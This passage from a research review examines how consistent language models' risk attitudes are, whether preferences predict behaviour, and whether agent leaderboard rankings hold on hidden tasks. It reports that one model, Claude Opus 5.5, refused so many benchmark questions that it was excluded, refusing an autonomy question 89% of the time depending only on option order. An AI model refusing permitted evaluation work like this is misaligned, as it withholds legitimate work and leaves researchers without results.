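Stability in the narrow test only partly carried over to other tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent of the stable models. Its choices did not change with the beneficiary or with any consequence attached to the tokens, yet it would accept about $9.2 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Gemini was also almost perfectly stable across wordings, but its certainty equivalent fell by 1.06 tokens when it chose for a person and the tokens stood for money. Grok 4.6 is not among the nine models in the beneficiary test. Opus 5, the least stable model, was also highly sensitive to context.

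A model that was stable in one test wasn't always stable in another. None of the 21 conditions clearly changed Sonnet 5's attitude to risk, but its caution rose more with the stakes than that of any other model in the table. Llama showed the reverse pattern.

Llama's results also depended on the form of the test. Its risk premium never exceeded 4% in the test of rising stakes, but the study's figures imply a premium of roughly 15% for a bet of the same shape, worth $200 on average, in a separate set of bare gambles. The prompt for rising stakes stated the gamble's expected value, which may have steered Llama toward that value. Llama was also more cautious about dollars than about tokens in otherwise identical gambles, which explains part of its count of 15.

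Opus 5 had a risk premium above 20% in six of the 13 realistic scenarios. The largest shift came when it had to choose how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. In one run, it preferred a guaranteed 14 decisions in 100 to a gamble averaging 45. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini were strongly risk-averse in only one scenario, which involved a teachers' pension fund.

How sensitive Opus 5 looks depends on the definition. In a direct comparison, it was reliably more cautious for a person than for itself, by 1.1 tokens. The table counts only larger departures from the model's baseline, and none of the token conditions for Opus 5 qualify. The study's separate domain-sensitivity measure counts only switches between risk-averse and risk-seeking. Every model scores zero on it, including Opus 5, whose large shifts all made it more cautious.

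Mikaelson and colleagues excluded one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, from the comparisons because it refused so many questions. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first. This is a severe failure of robustness to an irrelevant change, and leaving the model out makes the newest models look steadier as a group.

### Does a model's rank carry over?

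A model's attitude to risk may shift between domains while its rank among other models stays the same. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Each model first rated how risky the situation was, then chose one of five actions from cautious to bold. Comparing actions at the same perceived risk distinguishes a bold model from one that underestimates the risk.

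Five of the six models ranked in the same order of risk-taking in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, took the most risk in the drone task and was the most cautious in the other two. Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results is similar to leaving out inconvenient prompt wordings, but the match among the other five is still unlikely to be chance. Five models would rank in the same order in three tasks by chance once in 14,400 times, or at most about once in 2,400 after allowing for the choice of which model to drop.

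For a similar level of perceived risk, Grok 4 chose its usual action in 80% of trials on average, the lowest figure of the six models. This inconsistency within tasks gave some warning that its place in the order would change between them. However, Qwen3-Max kept its place even though its risk ratings for identical drone situations varied enormously.

Measures of risk attitude agree poorly in people too. A meta-analysis of these measures by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 respondents. Behavioral measures, such as lottery choices like the token gamble, had an average retest reliability of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. The average correlation between different measures was only 0.17, and poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement. The retests were often years apart, so the reliability figures aren't comparable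 with repeated runs of a model. But the low correlations are a good reason not to assume that one lottery measures a general attitude to risk in either people or models.

### One rule instead of one attitude

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one. The calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, so a model could seem to have a firm attitude to risk when it was only applying a formula.

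To test this, the study compared older and newer models from seven families and had other language models classify the explanations for their choices. The older models could already do the arithmetic. When they chose against the expected value, most still stated it in at least 93% of cases, and they rarely got it wrong. But they were more likely than the newer models to give the scenario more weight than the numbers. Among answers from OpenAI's models that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the scenario completely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. As the study acknowledges, these explanations may not reflect how the models made their choices.

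Context changed the attitude of newer models less often than that of older ones, but not in every family. Across the seven families, it did so in 65 of 131 usable conditions for older models and 43 of 141 for newer ones. The whole improvement came from the Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, where the number of changed conditions fell from 39 to about three. By subtraction, the number in the other three families (Llama, Kimi and GLM) rose from 26 to about 40. For Llama and GLM, the study attributes the apparent increase to the newer models' greater caution about bare gambles, which moved the baseline away from their answers to the scenarios.

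Models can also be stable when they aren't maximizing expected value. In scenarios where a low result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, models were risk-averse but hardly changed with the wording. Their certainty equivalents moved by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 (the gamble's worst payoff) to 1 (its best), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 where the prompt left the consequences of a low result open. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on a single rule, such as maximizing the average or never risking a disaster.

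In the test of rising stakes, the four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew, even though the prompt gave the expected value and they didn't need to calculate it.

### When a change of attitude is reasonable

Choosing between a certain 4 units and an even chance of 0 or 10 is different when the units are doses of a life-saving medicine rather than dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that we may want a model to take more care when the stakes are high, when it acts for someone else or when the law limits the risks it may take. Opus 5's replies about the pension fund, for instance, included the point that a shortfall hurts teachers more than an equal surplus helps them. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the most consistent models as strikingly insensitive to legal and moral constraints, and warn that newer models may have lost some subtlety.

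Sensitivity makes a model harder to predict from a small test, even when each of its choices is defensible. A low spread in a disposition is clearly good only across changes that shouldn't affect it. Judging the spread across stakes and beneficiaries requires first deciding how much the attitude should change, and the benchmark doesn't set a target for that.

### From stated choices to behavior

Mikaelson and colleagues offer their risk profiles as a tool for predicting what models will do, but say they haven't tested whether the profiles predict agents' behavior. Research on other preferences suggests that they may not.

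In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. Two ways of asking gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The preferences also closely matched the models' advice on where a user should donate, but they had little effect on how well the models worked. When the models were told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though that test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

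Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more sensitive test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They used each of seven models' choices to rank outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of choices held back from the analysis. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that the best entry would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the judges could detect better work.

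In both studies, preferences predicted answers to similar questions much better than they predicted performance. Neither study measured risk-taking, so a risk benchmark needs its own test, for example with agents that manage a simulated budget. The test should check whether risk profiles predict the agents' choices better than the assumption that every model maximizes expected value. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two would give nearly the same predictions at ordinary stakes, so the test would be most informative for models like Opus 5, whose profiles predict different choices.

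## An industrial-agent competition: do public rankings predict hidden ones?

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, a competition led from IBM in autumn 2025, tested whether the system that leads a public leaderboard also leads on unseen tasks. Its 149 registered teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance, which look up sensor readings, match faults to sensors and plan repairs for equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the agents' public scores with their scores on hidden tasks.

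Every agent used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition compared the prompts and software around that model. In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt that gets the model to break a request into steps. In the execution track, they kept the planning prompt fixed and changed the software that carries out the steps.

The public and hidden phases each had 11 scenarios, which an agent either passed or failed, so one scenario was worth about 9.1 points. During the public phase, teams could submit up to 50 times. They saw their score and a breakdown of their errors, but never the questions. The organizers then ran each team's best public submission on the hidden scenarios.

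| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Spearman correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 | 9 |

The team that led the public execution ranking fell from 72.73 to 45.45, a drop of three scenarios, while two others rose from 45.45 to 63.64, a gain of two scenarios each.

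### How different were the hidden scenarios?

The main text of the competition's report describes the hidden scenarios as novel and from "unseen asset classes", but most of the hidden scenarios listed in its appendix involve the same equipment as the public ones.

| Public scenario | Hidden scenario |
|---|---|
| Get the metadata for Chiller 6 | Get the metadata for Chiller 3 |
| Is the forecasting model TTM supported? | Is the forecasting model LSTM supported? |
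| Summarize a chiller's events in June 2020 | Summarize the same chiller's events in the first week of June 2020 |

These are closely related but are not paraphrases, since the correct answers can differ. A good agent should have handled both versions, so the execution result is more surprising than it would be for new kinds of machine.

Picking each team's best submission probably explains part of the 11.3-point fall in planning scores, because a best score tends to be a lucky one. If chance moved a team's score by a standard deviation of 10 points between submissions, the best of four would beat the team's average by about 10 points. Teams made fewer submissions in the execution track, which left less room for this effect. Execution scores fell by only 1.4 points, and both tracks apparently used the same scenarios, so the hidden scenarios weren't necessarily harder.

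The public planning scores also barely separated the leading teams. Four tied for first at 72.73, and the available code for one of them matched the organizers' starter template.

### What 20 teams and 13 teams can establish

An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ among $n$ teams comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ to a scale on which its error is close to normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

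For planning, $z$ is 0.85 with a margin of 0.48, which converts back to a correlation interval of 0.36 to 0.87. Public planning scores therefore carried some information about hidden ones, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the prediction was weak or very good. A competition would need about 50 teams for an 80% chance of showing that a true correlation of 0.69 is below 0.85.

For execution, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores contain no information about hidden performance, but data from 13 teams can't support a conclusion that strong. Public scores could still be moderately useful for predicting hidden ones.

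Short tests make such a result more likely even when teams' skill doesn't change between phases. With 11 equally hard scenarios and a success rate of 55%, the standard deviation of a team's score from chance alone is about 15 points. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and stayed the same in both phases. The expected correlation would be $10^2/(10^2+15^2)$, or 0.31, and with 13 teams the observed correlation would be −0.13 or lower about 8% of the time.

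The planning correlation is also less certain than it looks. An appendix to the competition's report gives 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04. These values fit a sample of 11, so the correlation probably covers only the teams that entered both tracks. Its confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.89.

The official ranking nevertheless gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones (60% and 30%). The remaining 10% went to a semantic-match score, but the organizers left it on a 0–1 scale while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added almost nothing to the total. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place. When Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, the official winner came first in 44% of them. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds a similar problem on other agent leaderboards, where close ranks often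 don't justify calling one system better than another.

### A proposal to rank systems by how well their standing carries over

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (June 2026), Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues draw on the competition's result to argue that a leaderboard should reward systems that keep their standing elsewhere, not just systems with a high average.

The worry that rankings may not hold up predates agents. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that accounting for correlations between test prompts can change model rankings on major benchmarks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for ImageNet, as evidence that rankings break down under a modest shift. That study is better evidence for the opposite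 view, because the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order even though accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

The proposal has three tests, from the mildest change to the strongest.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | A random split of one benchmark | Rank systems on some scenarios, then on the rest |
| Held-out subset | The kind of task | Rank on five kinds of task, including chillers, then on hydraulic pumps |
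| Altered scenarios | Wording, names, dates or irrelevant details | "Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06" |

They consider the first test so easy that passing it shows little. The third test depends on alterations that keep the task the same, but one of their examples may change it. That example replaces "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago", which refers to different data if "last week" means the past seven days.

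A correlation between two rankings describes a whole leaderboard and can't be used to rank a single system. For that, they propose a score for each system $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar Y_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is the system's average score, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of its scores on individual scenarios. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would be zero or more and add up to 1.

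As written, the formula can score a weaker system above a stronger one. If scenarios are graded pass or fail, a system that passes 70% of them has an interquartile range of 1, and one that passes 20% has a range of 0. With equal weights and equally steady ranks, the weaker system scores 0.17 higher. The formula also combines average scores with rank positions, which could repeat the competition's mistake with scales. A system that always comes last also gets no penalty for unsteady ranks.

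The plan for choosing the weights is partly circular. The study would pick the values that best predict ranks in the second and third tests, but $\sigma_c$ already includes a system's ranks in those tests. Computing $\sigma_c$ on separate scenarios would fix this.

### Where the thresholds come from

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues list four conditions that should hold if ordinary leaderboards are as unreliable as they believe, and commit to publishing their position as refuted if the conditions fail. Making such a commitment in advance is rare and useful. A rank correlation of 0.85 is the point at which they would consider their concern moot, not a pass mark for a good benchmark.

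They don't derive any of the four values. The second column works out what each one means in practice.

| Condition | What the value amounts to |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests | At 0.85, about 17% of pairs of systems still change order |
| The top three systems drop out of the top five in at least 10% of splits | Chance could do this if the leading systems are nearly tied |
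| Correlation above 0.2 between a system's average and its variance across tests | With 20 systems and no real link, chance gives more than 0.2 about one time in five |
| Overlap below 0.85 between the top ten by the new score and by the average | Two lists that differ by a single system overlap by 9/11, or 0.82 |

Any difference between the two lists meets the last condition. The first is harder to judge, because the importance of one swapped pair in six depends on which systems swap and how far apart they are.

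A fixed threshold of 0.85 also ignores how well a ranking repeats when the same test is rerun. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, ran eight agents three times on the same tasks. Kendall's τ between rounds was 0.79 to 0.86, and the Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.90 to 0.95. A Spearman correlation of 0.85 on new tasks would be only slightly lower. On a test with 11 scenarios, the correlation between reruns might also fall below 0.85. It would be better to judge the correlation on new tasks against the correlation between reruns.

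The existing evidence is inconclusive, as the proposal acknowledges. The interval for planning reaches 0.87, just past the threshold, and the execution result is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Another study cited in the proposal found correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six agent benchmarks. In one industrial benchmark, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, but a lower average doesn't show that the ranking changed.

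As of June, the authors had not fitted the weights or run their pilot. They planned to scale back the claim if the pilot's correlation on held-out scenarios exceeds 0.95 for all three agent designs, run the full study if it is between 0.65 and 0.95, and run a smaller study if it is lower. No pilot results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### A test that a robustness metric would have to pass

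The competition compared two sets of performance scores, so it shows that a public ranking can be a poor predictor of a hidden one, but not that a robustness metric would have predicted it better. How well a ranking holds in a new setting can depend heavily on what it measures. *Read and Ignore* (2026) ranked ten models acting as agents in a bare test environment and again in four public-service scenarios. The rankings by how often the models produced something were fairly similar in the two settings (a Spearman correlation of 0.79), but the rankings by how often they read the available records were not (0.19).

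To test a robustness metric, a researcher needs three numbers for each model $m$: its accuracy $A_m$ and robustness score $R_m$ on public tasks, and its result $H_m$ on hidden ones. The researcher then fits two forecasts:

$$\hat H_m = b_0 + b_1 A_m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat H_m = b_0 + b_1 A_m + b_2 R_m$$

Fitting both on all the models would favor the second, because an extra term can never make the fit worse. The comparison therefore has to use models left out of the fit. The usual measure is

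$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (H_m - \hat H_m)^2}{\sum_m (H_m - \bar H)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than always predicting the average hidden result $\bar H$. Unlike an ordinary $R^2$, it can be negative. The gain from the metric is the difference between the two values. Leaving out whole families of models at a time is safer than leaving out single models, since models from the same developer tend to share training data and weaknesses.

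A robustness score could pass this test without measuring anything beyond skill. Accuracy on a short benchmark is a noisy estimate of skill, and robustness tends to rise with accuracy, so the robustness score can improve the forecast by acting as a second noisy estimate. It also takes more answers to compute. If it uses ten wordings, the accuracy in the first forecast should be averaged over the same ten. Otherwise, the robustness score has the advantage of extra data.

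Researchers need to fix the hidden tasks and the result they will forecast in advance. Forecasting accuracy on the hidden tasks tests a different use of the metric from forecasting how often answers change on new tasks and templates, like those Sadrieh held out.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have run this test on a robustness metric. The closest, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026), tested whether scores on commonsense benchmarks help predict results on eight other tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm or tracking a character's false beliefs. It covered 23 open models from six families. The baseline predictions used each model's size and its scores on three unrelated benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans then added the commonsense scores and predicted the results for each family's models using data from the other five families.

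The gains were large for two tasks. On False Beliefs, $R^2_{\text{out}}$ for accuracy rose to 0.48, and on TRIP, which tests whether short stories are physically plausible, it rose to 0.45. The gain on False Beliefs was 0.77, which implies that the baseline was easy to improve on, since it scored about −0.28, worse than predicting the average for every model. For sarcasm and one other task, every forecast had a negative $R^2_{\text{out}}$.

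Two of the benchmarks came in both original and paraphrased versions. The paraphrased versions didn't give better forecasts, as they should have if rewording made the questions a more faithful measure of ability. Scores on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on False Beliefs. The correlation was 0.35 for WinoWhat, the paraphrased version of WinoGrande.

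These are all performance scores, but the data could be used to test whether a robustness metric improves the forecasts. Gevers and Daelemans could add the difference between a model's WinoGrande and WinoWhat scores, which is a crude robustness metric. However, with only 23 models and accuracy already in the forecast, the metric would need a correlation of about 0.57 or more with the remaining variation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

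*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) ran a similar comparison for agents. It predicted whether individual attempts at a task would succeed, first from a benchmark score and features of the task, then with measures of the model's abilities added. Each forecast was fitted on five models and tested on the sixth. Adding these measures made little difference, and the study concludes that the results don't establish a reliable advantage, which would be hard to show with only six models.

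### Two numbers that predict most benchmark scores

Accuracy on a single benchmark is too weak a baseline, because scores on other benchmarks are often available and benchmark scores predict each other well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and finds that two numbers per model capture most of the differences between models. The first roughly measures general ability. The second separates kinds of task, with long documents and coding at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other.

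They report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance, but this figure comes from small parts of the data. The calculation needs blocks with no missing scores, and only 23.3% of the cells in the 84 × 133 table are filled.

| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 95.9% |

Two factors will almost always explain much of the variance in blocks this small. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain at least 40% of the variance even if all five mattered equally.

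The prediction tests are more convincing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. Their method, BenchPress, adjusts for how strong the model is and how hard the benchmark is, then uses two factors to describe what remains. Its median error was 4.6 points, and using more than two factors made predictions worse. When two models' true scores differed by at least 5 points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

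They also predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only models released earlier. With five of a new model's scores known, the median error was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6. But these medians count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten makes 40% of the errors zero, so the median error on the remaining scores must be larger.

A serious baseline should also include model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor extracted from benchmark scores appears to be largely a proxy for size. A statistical model that treated size as one influence on ability and allowed for measurement error better predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit.

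A useful robustness metric might improve only slightly on a baseline like this. If it explained 10% of the variance that BenchPress leaves unexplained, the typical error would fall from 4.6 points to about 4.4. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take nearly 80 models, about as many as the whole table contains, and each would need a robustness score measured in the same way.

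Robustness may predict the size of a forecast's error better than its direction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different testing software can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points. A prompt-sensitive model's score should shift more, but it could move up or down. A second version of the test would therefore measure whether fragile models' scores land further from their forecasts, in either direction, than those of robust models with the same accuracy.
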